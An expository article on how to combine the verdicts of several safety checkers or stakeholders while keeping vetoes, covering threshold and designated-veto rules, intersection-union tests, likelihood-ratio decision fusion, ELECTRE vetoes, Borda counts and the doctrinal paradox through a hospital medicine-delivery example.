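# Preserving vetoes when combining the verdicts of several safety checkers or stakeholders

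## What does it mean to combine verdicts and keep a veto?

Many decisions need approval from more than one party. A building plan goes to the fire inspector and the planning office, a large payment needs two signatures, and several reviewers check a change to a computer program. Each party gives a verdict, and a rule combines the verdicts into one answer. When the parties disagree, the rule determines whether one objection stops the plan, a majority can outvote the objector, or a single approval is enough. Such rules appear under different names in social choice theory (the study of how groups turn individual judgements into a collective one), reliability engineering and computer access control.

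Suppose a hospital wants to deliver medicines to patients who cannot leave home. It has five plans and has given each a utility score, a number for how much good the plan would do. Three checkers review every plan, one for privacy, one for budget and one for physical safety.

| Plan | Utility | Privacy | Budget | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 90 | allow | allow | forbid |
| Courier firm that keeps the patient list | 80 | forbid | allow | allow |
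| Nurse in a car, every day | 70 | allow | forbid | allow |
| Weekly van round | 60 | allow | allow | allow |
| Lockers in local shops | 40 | allow | allow | allow |

The five plans are the options, meaning the actions, plans or outputs that someone may choose. A checker is any person or thing that judges whether an option is allowed. The budget checker could be one line in a spreadsheet, and the safety checker could be an engineer. Some checkers are also stakeholders, whose objections count because of their rights or interests and not only as evidence that something is wrong. One example is a patient who refuses to have her address passed on. A verdict is an approval ("allow"), an objection ("forbid"), or nothing, as when a checker is down or has not replied.

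The options that the combined verdicts allow form the permitted set, and the hospital chooses the highest-scoring plan in it. If one objection is enough to block a plan, the permitted set contains the van and the lockers, and the hospital buys a van. If the permitted set is empty, the hospital uses a fallback option, which here means that relatives keep collecting the medicines at the hospital counter.

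Checkers can make two kinds of mistake. A missed violation is an option that breaks a constraint and goes ahead anyway. The van round would be one if the driver left the patient list on the dashboard for anyone to read and the privacy checker hadn't thought of that. A false block is an objection that stops an acceptable option. The safety objection would be one if the drones flew only over empty fields and were perfectly safe. The more usual terms, false positive and false negative, can refer to either mistake, depending on what the test looks for. A smoke alarm looks for fire, so when burnt toast sets it off, that false positive is a false block. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026), panels of language models review database queries and a "positive" is a query judged correct, so a false positive is a missed violation.

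### First the permitted set, then the score

The hospital first narrows the set of all options, S, to the permitted ones, K(S), and then chooses the best element of K(S), which may be much worse than the best element of S. The economist Amartya Sen described this method, and *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) compares it with the more common approach in economics, which is to rewrite the preferences so that the person behaves "as if" maximising something else. In Sen's examples both methods lead to the same actions. But a permitted set written by hand works for only one problem, and *Higher-Order Decision Theory* asks for a general rule: in any situation, look first at the permissible actions and then maximise. Checkers supply such a rule, since they can also judge a sixth plan if the hospital adds one.

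Utility does not affect which actions pass the first stage. In *The geometry of moral decision making* (2025), the action with the highest utility is ineligible if it lies outside the set of allowed actions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) builds the same order into its utilitarian principle, under which an action must satisfy the other ethical principles before it counts as an option for maximising utility.

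A veto differs from a low score because it blocks an option whatever the other checkers say and however much utility the option has. If the hospital instead subtracted 20 points for each objection, the drones would fall from 90 to 70 and still beat the van at 60. A penalty of 40 would bring them down to 50, so the van would win, but a drone service worth 110 would still beat it. If utility has a known ceiling, a penalty larger than the whole range can keep a forbidden option from beating a permitted one, but no finite penalty can guarantee this when the score is open-ended. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which models ethical theories as computations, therefore writes rule constraints as a hard barrier. A course of action that satisfies every rule gets the sum of its utilities over time, and any other course gets minus infinity.

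The barrier can rule out every option. In *Bounded Morality*, a course of action is admissible only if the constraints hold at every moment up to the planning horizon, so a longer horizon can remove options but never add any. Extending the constraints to more people or things has the same effect. A system with vetoes therefore needs a fallback option planned in advance.

One alternative keeps the priority of constraints without a filter. *Absolutist AI* (2023) ranks acts lexicographically, first by how well they uphold the agent's duties and then, only to break ties, by value. If at least one plan breaks no duty and the verdicts are certain, this picks the same plan as the filter. When every plan breaks some duty, the filter returns an empty set, while the lexicographic method picks the plan with the least serious breach. The two also differ under risk. Almost any act carries some small chance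 of a violation, so exact ties would be rare and value would hardly ever affect the lexicographic ranking. *Absolutist AI* therefore rounds the expected weight of the duties before comparing acts. With rounding to whole units, a 2% and a 30% risk of one unit of violation both become zero, and value decides between them. This is a sensible way to make absolutism usable, but it isn't a strict veto, because below the rounding threshold a plan with a higher risk of violation can still be chosen for its greater value.

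Moral philosophers disagree on how strict such limits should be. In *Deontological ethics*, McNaughton and Rawling (2011) use "constraints" for moral restrictions that may require a person not to maximise the good. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Other deontologists allow constraints to be broken, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. The two-stage procedure is compatible with either view, because it specifies only what an objection does while it stands, not whether anyone has the authority to lift it.

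### One scale of rules

The first stage is trivial with a single checker, but when there are several, each produces its own permitted set, and the rule has to combine these sets into one. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) does this for a robot that follows several ethical principles. It takes the intersection of what the highest-ranked applicable principles permit, so an option has to pass all of them. It also mentions the union as a more permissive alternative. In the hospital example, the intersection contains the van and the lockers, while the union contains all five plans because each has at least one approval.

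Between the intersection and the union lie the rules that count. Let there be n checkers, all of whom answer, and let v be the objection threshold, the number of objections needed to block an option. An option gets through if it draws at most v − 1 objections. Since every checker who does not object approves, that is the same as drawing at least n − v + 1 approvals. So "v objections block" and "n − v + 1 approvals are needed" are one rule in two wordings. For five checkers:

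| Objections that block | Approvals needed | Name of the rule | Who holds a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | any-veto rule | every checker |
| 2 | 4 | | nobody |
| 3 | 3 | majority | nobody |
| 4 | 2 | | nobody |
| 5 | 1 | any-approver rule | nobody |
| 1 from the named checker, or 3 from anyone | 3, including the named checker's | designated veto with majority | the named checker |

The majority rule has the same number in both columns only because five is odd. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) sets the majority threshold at (n + 1)/2 and assumes an odd n for this reason. With 14 checkers and a rule that requires 8 approvals, 7 objections block an option, so a tie counts against the option.

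The last column uses a definition from social choice theory. In *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Chen and Endriss (2017) consider groups whose members disagree about which arguments in a debate attack which others, but their definition applies unchanged to options. A checker has veto power if, whatever the verdicts, the permitted set contains only options that checker allows. Under any threshold of two or more objections, no checker has veto power, because an option is still permitted when one checker objects and all the others approve.

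People often use "veto" more loosely than this. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on faulty student programs. Their preferred rule, which they call a "minority veto", rejects a piece of feedback if at least four models vote "invalid". No single model can reject feedback on its own, so no model has a veto under Chen and Endriss's definition.

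The rule in the bottom row of the table doesn't fit on the scale, because it depends on who objects as well as how many do. The United Nations Security Council is a familiar example. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of fifteen votes, and a vote against it by any of the five permanent members defeats it. If the hospital required two approvals out of three and also gave its safety checker a veto, the drones would be ruled out and the courier firm would win with 80. Under a plain majority, the drones would have won. If only the safety checker's verdict counted, social choice theorists would call the rule a dictatorship.

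Chen and Endriss find rules with designated vetoes unfair because they give some members more influence than others. Rules that only count verdicts satisfy a condition called anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two members swap verdicts. The fairness objection is serious among citizens or colleagues, but much weaker for a panel of instruments and classifiers, since nobody owes them an equal say. For such a panel, the case for or against a designated veto has to rest on what information the checker has or whom it protects.

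Engineers and programmers use other words for these rules. In reliability engineering, a k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n components work, so it fails at the (n − k + 1)th failure, as *Reliability properties of k-out-of-n systems with one cold standby unit* (2019) notes. If "works" is taken to mean "approves", this is the conversion given above. *Reliability Improvement of Circular k-out-of-n* (2023) distinguishes k-out-of-n:G systems, which function when k units are good, from k-out-of-n:F systems, which fail when k units have failed. Engineers call a system that needs every component to work (k = n) a series system, and one that needs only one (k = 1) a parallel system.

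In access-control software, which decides who may open which file, the combining rule is a setting. OASIS, a standards body, names the options in its September 2024 draft of XACML 4.0, a language for writing access policies. Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny decides the result whatever the other policies return. "Permit-overrides" gives a single Permit the same effect. A third setting, "first-applicable", takes the result of the first policy in the list that applies to the request. It is not in the table because reordering the list can change the result.

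### What "unanimous" leaves open

People often describe the any-veto rule as unanimity, but the word is ambiguous. "The panel decides unanimously" can mean that approval must be unanimous, so each checker can block an option alone, or that objection must be unanimous, so an option is blocked only when all checkers forbid it and no checker has a veto. These two rules are at opposite ends of the scale.

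Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, separate the readings by giving a rule two thresholds, one for accepting and one for rejecting, each a share of the voters who do not abstain. If neither threshold is reached, the group abstains. Under their symmetric unanimity rule, the group accepts only if every such voter accepts and rejects only if every such voter rejects. Their asymmetric version also needs all of them to accept but only one to reject, which is the any-veto rule. A federal criminal jury in the United States follows the symmetric rule, since it must be unanimous to convict or to acquit and otherwise hangs. Whether the symmetric rule gives each checker a veto depends on what happens after a split. Each checker has one if an option without a group verdict stays blocked, but if the option goes ahead unless the group rejects it, a single approval is enough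 to let it through.

The conversion between objections and approvals also assumed that everyone answers. Suppose four of five checkers approve and the fifth is silent. The rule "one objection blocks" lets the option through because it treats silence as approval, which is known as failing open. The rule "five approvals are needed" stops the option because it treats silence as objection, which is known as failing closed. Whoever words the rule chooses between the two, perhaps without noticing. In Jain and colleagues' work, 9.7% of the models' verdicts came back without a usable label. They describe blocking on a few "invalid" votes as conceptually equivalent to demanding a large majority of "valid" ones, and add that the second rule defaults to "invalid" where data are missing. Their example of a large majority is 10 of 14, though the exact equivalent of blocking on four objections is 11.

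### A panel of five

Each of the hospital's checkers covers a different constraint. When the privacy checker approves the drones and the safety checker forbids them, both can be right, and the approval is not evidence against the objection. On other panels, every member answers the same question. Ullah and Serwadda drew committees of one to six language models from a pool of six, showed each member a request, the database layout and a candidate query, and asked whether the query was correct. They accepted the query only if every member said yes. On such a panel, a split vote means at least one member is wrong, and the number of objections is evidence of which members are wrong.

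We can compare the rules using a standard example of this second kind, in which five checkers judge one constraint, such as whether a plan would endanger anyone. Each checker catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable options. These rates describe a single checker, while the panel's performance also depends on the objection threshold and on correlated errors, meaning that checkers err on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) separates the same two influences for machines, using a reliability formula with one factor for the counting rule and another for the dependence between components.

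Whether this panel is a series or a parallel system depends on the option it is judging. Under the any-veto rule, an acceptable option needs all five approvals, so for good options the checkers form a series system, and one false alarm is enough to reject the option. For violations they form a parallel system, because only one checker has to catch the problem.

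## When should a single objection be decisive?

Whether one objection should block an option depends on why the objection counts. An objection from the hospital's budget checker counts because every plan must stay within budget, and no finding about privacy can change that. If five engineers examine the same drone and one objects, the objection is evidence of a fault, but the other four engineers' judgments are evidence too. A patient's refusal to share her address counts because the decision is hers. A veto can rest on logic, evidence or authority, and each needs a different justification.

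### Logic: every constraint must hold

A single correct objection is decisive when each checker tests a different constraint and an acceptable option must meet them all. If an option must be private, affordable and safe, for example, failing any one of these makes it unacceptable.

Checkers sometimes object or approve wrongly, so we also need to know how their mistakes combine. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer of upholstery fabric. The industry specification sets nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, 15,000 cycles of surface abrasion and a pass in a flammability test. Berger's procedure tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, because the hypothesis to reject is that the fabric fails at least one standard (a union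 of ways to fail) and the alternative is that it meets all of them (an intersection).

If each of the nine tests passes a fabric that breaks that test's standard at most 5% of the time, the whole set accepts an unacceptable fabric at most 5% of the time. For example, a fabric that breaks the fire standard must pass every test to be accepted, including the fire test, which it passes at most 5% of the time. The other eight tests can lower that figure but never raise it. This holds whether the tests' errors are independent or closely linked, which is useful because, as Berger notes, some of the nine measurements are probably correlated, and a realistic joint model of them would be very difficult to write down.

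When every test must approve, the individual tests also don't have to become stricter as their number grows. Under an any-approver rule they would, because each test would give a bad option another chance to slip through. With five independent tests at 5%, it would succeed 22.6% of the time. Berger draws this contrast in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). Both cases arise when companies try out product changes on some of their users. According to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a team that wants an improvement in at least one of M metrics must test each at the error level α/M, where α is the error rate it will tolerate overall. A team that needs every metric to be no worse than before can test each one at the full α.

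The weakest check limits the guarantee. If the budget check misses 1% of violations, the privacy check 5% and the safety check 20%, the hospital can guarantee only that it will miss at most 20% of violations.

*Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) calls the intersection-union test conservative because its real error rate is usually below α. An option that breaks two constraints is accepted only if both tests err, which happens 0.25% of the time if they are independent and each errs 5% of the time. But Berger shows that under mild conditions the error rate reaches α in the worst case, when an option narrowly fails one constraint and easily meets all the others. A designer who expects most violations to involve only one constraint should therefore not count on an error rate below α.

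When any single objection can block an option, adding checkers increases the rate of false blocks, because an acceptable option has to pass every check. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of acceptable options and the errors are independent, three checkers block 14% of acceptable options, ten block 40% and twenty block 64%. If the false alarms all fell on the same options, even twenty checkers would block only 5%.

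*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions one remedy: raising the error level of each test. This reduces false blocks, but an option that breaks a single constraint then gets through at the higher rate. There may be no better way to combine the same tests. Berger cites a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann which implies that, under stricter conditions, requiring every test to pass gives the fewest false blocks of any rule in a broad class with the same guarantee. Larger samples or better tests would help more.

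The theorem doesn't fix α at 5%, and a good choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, discussed trials that compare a new version of a drug with the original. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, replied that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision and not purely an inference. He analyzed a simple trial using explicit gains and losses, and his result differed seriously from that of the usual significance tests. His objection shows that the strictness of each test should depend on the consequences of mistakes and on probabilities. The logical ground for a veto remains, because a drug that fails one requirement still fails.

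### Evidence: when one objection outweighs the approvals

The harm from a wrong decision and the probability of a violation matter even more when several checkers test the same constraint. If one checker objects and four approve, the decision should depend on how likely a violation is given all five verdicts.

The calculation is easiest in odds. If 1% of options violate the constraint, the odds of a violation before any check are 1 to 99. Each verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that verdict for a violation divided by its probability for an acceptable option. For an objection, this is the catch rate divided by the false-flag rate. For an approval, it is the share of violations the checker misses divided by the share of acceptable options it passes. We can multiply the ratios of several checkers if their errors are independent both among violations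 and among acceptable options.

In this example, a specialist replaces one member of the five-checker panel. Like the other members, the specialist catches 80% of violations, but it wrongly flags only 0.01% of acceptable options, while the others wrongly flag 5%. The last column gives the natural logarithm of each ratio, so we can add the logarithms instead of multiplying the ratios.

| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm |
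|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checker objects | 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 | +2.77 |
| Ordinary checker approves | 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 | −1.56 |
| Specialist objects | 0.80 / 0.0001 = 8,000 | +8.99 |
| Specialist approves | 0.20 / 0.9999 = 0.20 | −1.61 |

Suppose one ordinary checker objects and four other ordinary checkers approve. The combined ratio is 16 × 0.21⁴, or about 0.031, so the probability of a violation falls from 1% to about 0.03% despite the objection. If the specialist objects instead and four ordinary checkers approve, the combined ratio is about 15.7 and the probability rises from 1% to about 13.7%.

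Whether to block depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a false block. Suppose it is 100 times as bad. If p is the probability of a violation, blocking does less expected harm when 100 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above roughly 1%. The specialist's lone objection should therefore block the option, but the ordinary checker's should not. The ordinary checker's lone objection would be enough only if a missed violation were at least about 3,150 times as bad as a false block.

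The evidence justifies giving a checker a veto if its objection should still block the option when everyone else approves. In the example, a checker with an 80% catch rate meets this condition if its false-flag rate is below about 0.16%.

The specialist can block an option alone, but its approval counts for hardly more than any other checker's. If the specialist approves and two ordinary checkers object, the probability of a violation is about 2.2%, so the option should still be blocked. The best rule for this panel combines a designated veto for the specialist with a threshold of two objections among the other four checkers.

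Two separate fields arrived at this way of weighing verdicts. In one, a station receives reports from scattered sensors and has to decide whether, say, a target is present. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, explain that engineers prefer each sensor to send a short decision and not its raw measurements, because transmission power and bandwidth are limited. Chair and Varshney worked out in 1986 how the station should combine such decisions. In the terms used here, it should block when

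log(prior odds) + sum of the objectors' logarithms + sum of the approvers' logarithms > log(cost of a false block / cost of a missed violation).

*Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses the same weights to combine the outputs of several algorithms that look for sepsis in newborns.

The other field is the theory of expert voting. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that if experts judge independently and expert i is right with known probability pᵢ, the best rule is a weighted majority with weights log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better expert outweighs five of the weaker ones but not six. Their rule is the special case of Chair and Varshney's in which violations and acceptable options are equally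 common, each checker is equally accurate on both, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

In that special case, an expert who can outweigh everyone else's approvals can also outweigh everyone else's objections. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the smallest example, in which two experts have unequal competence and the optimal rule always follows the better one. Social choice theory calls such an expert a dictator. A checker can have a veto without being a dictator only if there is some asymmetry in the costs, in how common violations and acceptable options are, or between the weights of its objection and its approval.

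Language models used as judges can show this asymmetry. Most of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, an objection has a likelihood ratio of about 6 and an approval about 0.78, so one objection cancels roughly seven approvals. Thirteen approvals would still outweigh it, which fits the finding that four objections made a better threshold than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback, so its objection has a ratio of 3.3. A high catch rate alone is therefore a poor reason to give a checker a veto. A low false-flag rate matters more because it makes each objection stronger evidence of a real problem.

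All this assumes that we know the rates. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), Chair and Varshney's rule needs each sensor's error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs. The paper offers the Neyman-Pearson rule as an alternative, which catches as many true cases as possible within a set limit on false alarms. This rule needs no priors or costs, but someone still has to choose the limit. In *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013), a rule that uses the true catch and false-flag rates serves as an optimistic upper bound on performance, not as a realistic competitor.

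Very low false-flag rates are also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the specialist's rate is below 0.01%, we would need it to pass about 30,000 acceptable options in a row. Showing that the rate is below 0.16%, which is enough for a veto in the example, would take about 1,900. We would also need enough known violations to measure the catch rate.

The other weak point is the assumption that the checkers are independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of a single Qwen3 language model. If the four approvals in our example were one approval repeated, even the ordinary checker's objection would leave a 3.3% chance of a violation, which is enough to block.

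### Authority: when the objection is not evidence

A stakeholder's objection can be binding even if it isn't evidence of anything. If a hospital needs a patient's consent to give her address to a courier firm, her refusal rules that out, even if four other patients are happy to share theirs. The hospital doesn't need to know how often patients who refuse turn out to be right, because her refusal itself settles whether it has her consent. A false-flag rate can be calculated only for objections that can be checked against an independent fact, such as whether a drone's battery overheats.

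The patient can lift this kind of veto by changing her mind, whereas an engineer cannot make a drone safe by withdrawing an objection. New measurements can overturn the engineer's objection. They may persuade the patient, but they cannot overturn her refusal. Her authority covers her address but not the hospital's budget or deliveries to other patients.

The same person can object on grounds of both evidence and authority. If the patient says that the courier firm lost a customer list last year, she is giving evidence, which the hospital can check and weigh against other reports. She can still refuse if the story turns out to be false. Public offices can also combine the two grounds. A fire inspector may have the legal power to stop a building because inspectors usually know about fires, but the power holds even when the architect's consultant knows more. The permanent members' vetoes in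 the Security Council are a clearer case of authority, since they do not depend on those countries being better judges of the facts.

### Panels that mix the grounds

Many panels contain several kinds of checker. The hospital might have five engineers checking the drones for safety, one lawyer checking privacy, a spreadsheet checking the budget and a patient who has to consent. A two-level design handles such a panel by first combining the repeated checks of each constraint into one verdict and then requiring every constraint to pass. With the rates and costs used above, two objections from the five engineers would fail the plan on safety, while a single objection from the lawyer would fail it on privacy. The patient's consent is a separate constraint that only she can satisfy.

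Social choice theorists call this structure the premise-based procedure. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* describes the usual version, in which a majority decides each premise and the conclusion follows from those decisions. It adds that Dietrich and Mongin studied a wider class of procedures that allows rules other than majority for each premise. The two-level design needs this freedom because the right objection threshold can differ between constraints.

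When the same people judge every constraint, each person could instead reach an overall verdict and then vote on the plan as a whole. The two methods can give different results, which is known as the doctrinal paradox. Suppose Ann finds a plan private but unsafe, Ben finds it safe but not private, and Cleo finds it both private and safe. A majority finds the plan private and a majority finds it safe, so the premise-based procedure accepts it. Only Cleo would approve the plan as a whole, so a vote on the plan rejects it.

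Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compared the two methods for committees of any odd size. They assumed that members err independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right on each question. For the rate of wrong acceptance, they took the hardest case, in which exactly one of the two constraints fails. Deciding constraint by constraint is always better if wrong rejection has at least as much weight as wrong acceptance.

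If wrong acceptance counts for more than wrong rejection, the better method depends on how competent the members are. Let w be the weight on the rate of wrong acceptance and 1 − w the weight on the rate of wrong rejection. For a committee of three, deciding constraint by constraint is better exactly when each member's probability of being right is greater than w. Because w applies to error rates, it should reflect both how bad each error is and how common violations are. Suppose a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false block. Severity alone would put w at about 0.99, which would favour voting on the whole plan for nearly any real committee. But if only 1% of plans violate a constraint, w is about 0.5, and deciding constraint by constraint is better.

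A designer who worries about missed violations should keep the two levels and lower the objection threshold within each constraint, rather than switch to a vote on the whole plan, even when the weight w is 0.99. With three members who are each right 90% of the time, majority votes on each constraint wrongly accept 2.7% of the hardest cases, and a majority vote on the whole plan wrongly accepts 2.3%. If one objection is enough to fail a constraint, the figure drops to 0.07%. This also blocks 47% of acceptable plans, but the trade is worthwhile at that weight.

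The intersection-union guarantee also applies to the combined verdicts. If two objections from the five engineers are enough to fail a plan on safety, and the engineers' errors are independent, together they miss about 0.7% of unsafe plans. But if the lone lawyer misses 20% of privacy violations, the whole system is only guaranteed to miss no more than 20% of bad plans. A sixth engineer would not change that, but a second lawyer with the same catch rate and independent errors would cut the miss rate for privacy violations to 4%, provided that either lawyer could block the plan.

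Checks that look like repeats of each other may test different things. Five engineers may all judge whether a drone is safe, while one examines the battery and the other four examine the flight path. Those four will approve about as often whether the battery is faulty or sound, so their approvals have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provide almost no evidence about the battery. If the battery engineer has the panel's usual error rates, that engineer's objection means there is a 14% chance of a fault. In this case the hospital should treat the battery as a separate constraint and let that engineer's objection block the plan.

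## How can voting bring back an option that a checker has forbidden?

Suppose the hospital's checkers never make mistakes, so every objection marks a real violation. The way the hospital combines their answers can still produce a plan that one checker, or even every checker, has forbidden.

### A majority across different constraints

The courier firm would keep the patient list, which breaks the privacy rule. It breaks no other rule.

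| Checker | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | the firm keeps the patient list | forbid |
| Budget | the price is within budget | allow |
| Safety | nobody is in danger | allow |
| **Majority** | | **allow, 2 to 1** |

All three verdicts are correct, but majority rule requires a plan to meet only two of the three constraints. No plan on the hospital's list receives more than one objection, so majority rule permits all five, and the hospital buys the drones.

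The more constraints there are, the more violations a majority rule allows. If each of m constraints has its own checker and m is odd, an option can break (m − 1)/2 of them and still pass. Berger's upholstery fabric had nine standards to meet, so under a majority rule it could fail the flammability test and three others and still pass by 5 to 4. Even a rule requiring eight approvals out of nine would pass a fabric that failed only the flammability test.

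Majority voting also discards lone objections on panels whose members all look for the same kind of fault. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) compares three rules for combining several language models' flags on faulty steps in written reasoning. Under majority vote, a step counts as flagged only if more than half of the models cited it independently. On four panels of different models, this rule had a recall (the share of real faults it caught) of only 38% to 63%. It also had the highest precision of the three, meaning its flags were most often right. Some of the objections it discarded were false alarms because the models make mistakes, but if checkers never err, every discarded objection is a missed violation.

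### Averaging the checkers' scores

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict. Suppose each one rates from 0 to 1 how well the drones meet its constraint, and forbids them if the score is below 0.5.

| Checker | Score for the drones | Reaches 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.95 | yes |
| Budget | 0.90 | yes |
| Safety | 0.10 | no |
| **Average** | **0.65** | **yes** |
| **Lowest score** | **0.10** | **no** |

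In an average, high scores on privacy and budget can offset a low score on safety. Taking the lowest score instead preserves the veto, because it reaches 0.5 only if every score does.

Raising the threshold for the average score is a poor substitute for a veto. A forbidden plan with two perfect scores and a third just under 0.5 averages almost 0.833, so the threshold would have to be at least that high to block every forbidden plan. It would also block a plan that scores 0.8 on all three constraints, even though no checker forbids it. With ten checkers, the threshold would have to be 0.95.

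Giving safety more weight doesn't work well either. If the other two checkers share the remaining weight equally, safety needs about 52% to bring the drones' score below 0.5. Only one checker can hold more than half the weight, and even that checker would be overruled if it gave the drones 0.4, which is still a prohibition.

In multi-criteria analysis, which compares options on several measures at once, a family of methods called ELECTRE avoids this kind of compensation. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with two options, four equally weighted criteria and scores from 0 to 10.

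| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.125 |
| Option B | 8.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 8.100 |

Option A's average is 0.025 points higher than B's, although A is far behind on the fourth criterion. An ELECTRE method instead tests the claim that A is at least as good as B. The claim holds only if the criteria supporting it have enough combined weight and A does not trail by too much on any criterion. Three criteria, with 75% of the weight, support A. But A trails by 3.1 points on the fourth, more than the example's veto threshold of 3, so the claim fails however much weight the other criteria have. The reverse claim, that B is at least as good as A, survives because B never trails by more than 1.2. B therefore ranks above A. Figueira and colleagues point out that models based on weighted sums cannot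 include such a veto.

The veto need not come into force all at once. Dias and Mousseau (2006), in *Inferring Electre's veto-related parameters from outranking examples*, set out the formulas that two of the methods, ELECTRE III and ELECTRE TRI, use. Let D be the number of points by which A trails on a criterion. Opposition from that criterion is zero up to a preference threshold p, complete from the veto threshold v upwards, and (D − p)/(v − p) in between. If C is the share of the weight that supports the claim and the opposition d is greater than C, the credibility of the claim falls from C to

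C × (1 − d)/(1 − C).

In the example, C is 0.75, p is 2 and v is 3. If A trailed by 2.7 points, the credibility would still be 0.75. It would fall to 0.60 at 2.8 points, 0.30 at 2.9 and zero at 3. The analyst accepts the claim only if its credibility reaches a chosen level between 0.5 and 1. Even at the lowest level, 0.5, the fourth criterion defeats the claim once A trails by more than about 2.83 points, before the full veto takes effect at 3 points.

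Unlike a checker's prohibition, this veto applies to a comparison between two options. It stops A from counting as at least as good as B, but the hospital can still choose A if B drops out. ELECTRE TRI comes closer to a prohibition because it compares each option with fixed bounds between categories such as "reject" and "accept", so the result for one option doesn't depend on which others are available. *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM II* (2005) analyses a general class of such sorting methods, with and without vetoes, which includes the "pessimistic" version of ELECTRE TRI. To reproduce a checker's prohibitions exactly, the analyst would still have to set the bounds and thresholds so that every option the checker forbids triggers the veto.

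### Adding up rankings

Checkers can also rank the options from best to worst. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points to the option a checker ranks first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. The option with the most points across all checkers wins.

| Checker | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | drones | lockers | van |
| Budget | drones | van | lockers |
| Safety | van | lockers | drones (forbidden) |

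The drones win with 4 points, ahead of the van with 3 and the lockers with 2. The safety checker ranked the drones last, which is the strongest objection this ballot allows. A ranking doesn't distinguish the worst of three acceptable options from one that must not go ahead.

Under the Borda count, an option that more than half of the voters rank last cannot win. With m options, each voter gives out an average of (m − 1)/2 points per option, and such an option gets less than this average even if everyone else ranks it first. But if fewer than half rank it last, it can win when everyone else ranks it first and the remaining points are spread evenly enough among the other options. So one checker out of three can't be sure of blocking an option by ranking it last.

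Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, measure a rule's veto power by the smallest share of voters that is always enough to keep out the candidates they rank lowest. A smaller share means greater veto power. Borda does well on this measure, and they count it among the best rules for protecting minorities. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places, has the highest veto power of all the rules they rank, but even under this rule, only a group of more than half of the voters can be sure of keeping a candidate out.

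Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, has the lowest veto power. With five candidates, more than 80% of the voters must rank a candidate last to guarantee that she loses. In one example, a candidate wins with 22% of the first places although 58% of the voters rank her last.

The proportional veto core, a rule that Kondratev and Nesterov discuss, guarantees small groups a veto. Each group can strike out roughly the same share of the candidates as its share of the voters. A safety checker that is one of three voters could therefore strike out about a third of the options, which is not enough if it finds that most of them are dangerous.

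### Voting constraint by constraint

Voting can even bring back an option that every checker forbids. Suppose the hospital serves three towns, and each town has a checker who examines what the courier plan would do there. In North, the firm would share patients' addresses. In East, the long distances would put the plan over the town's budget. In South, drivers would leave medicines on doorsteps where children could open them.

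| Checker | Privacy | Budget | Safety | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | broken | met | met | forbid |
| East | met | broken | met | forbid |
| South | met | met | broken | forbid |
| **Majority** | **met** | **met** | **met** | **forbid, 3 to 0** |

If the hospital takes a majority vote on each constraint and approves any plan that wins every vote, it will approve this plan, even though the plan breaks a rule in every town and all three checkers correctly reported this.

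This is an extreme form of the doctrinal paradox, which appeared earlier when Ann, Ben and Cleo judged a plan. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, traces the name to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 work on court cases. In the standard example, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. A majority says yes to each question, but only one judge says yes to both and so finds the defendant liable.

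An option that every checker rejects can still pass a majority vote on each constraint, but only if there are at least three constraints. Suppose there are three checkers and two constraints. To pass, the option needs two findings of "met" on each constraint, or four in all. But each checker who rejects it has found at least one constraint broken, so the three checkers can give at most three findings of "met" between them.

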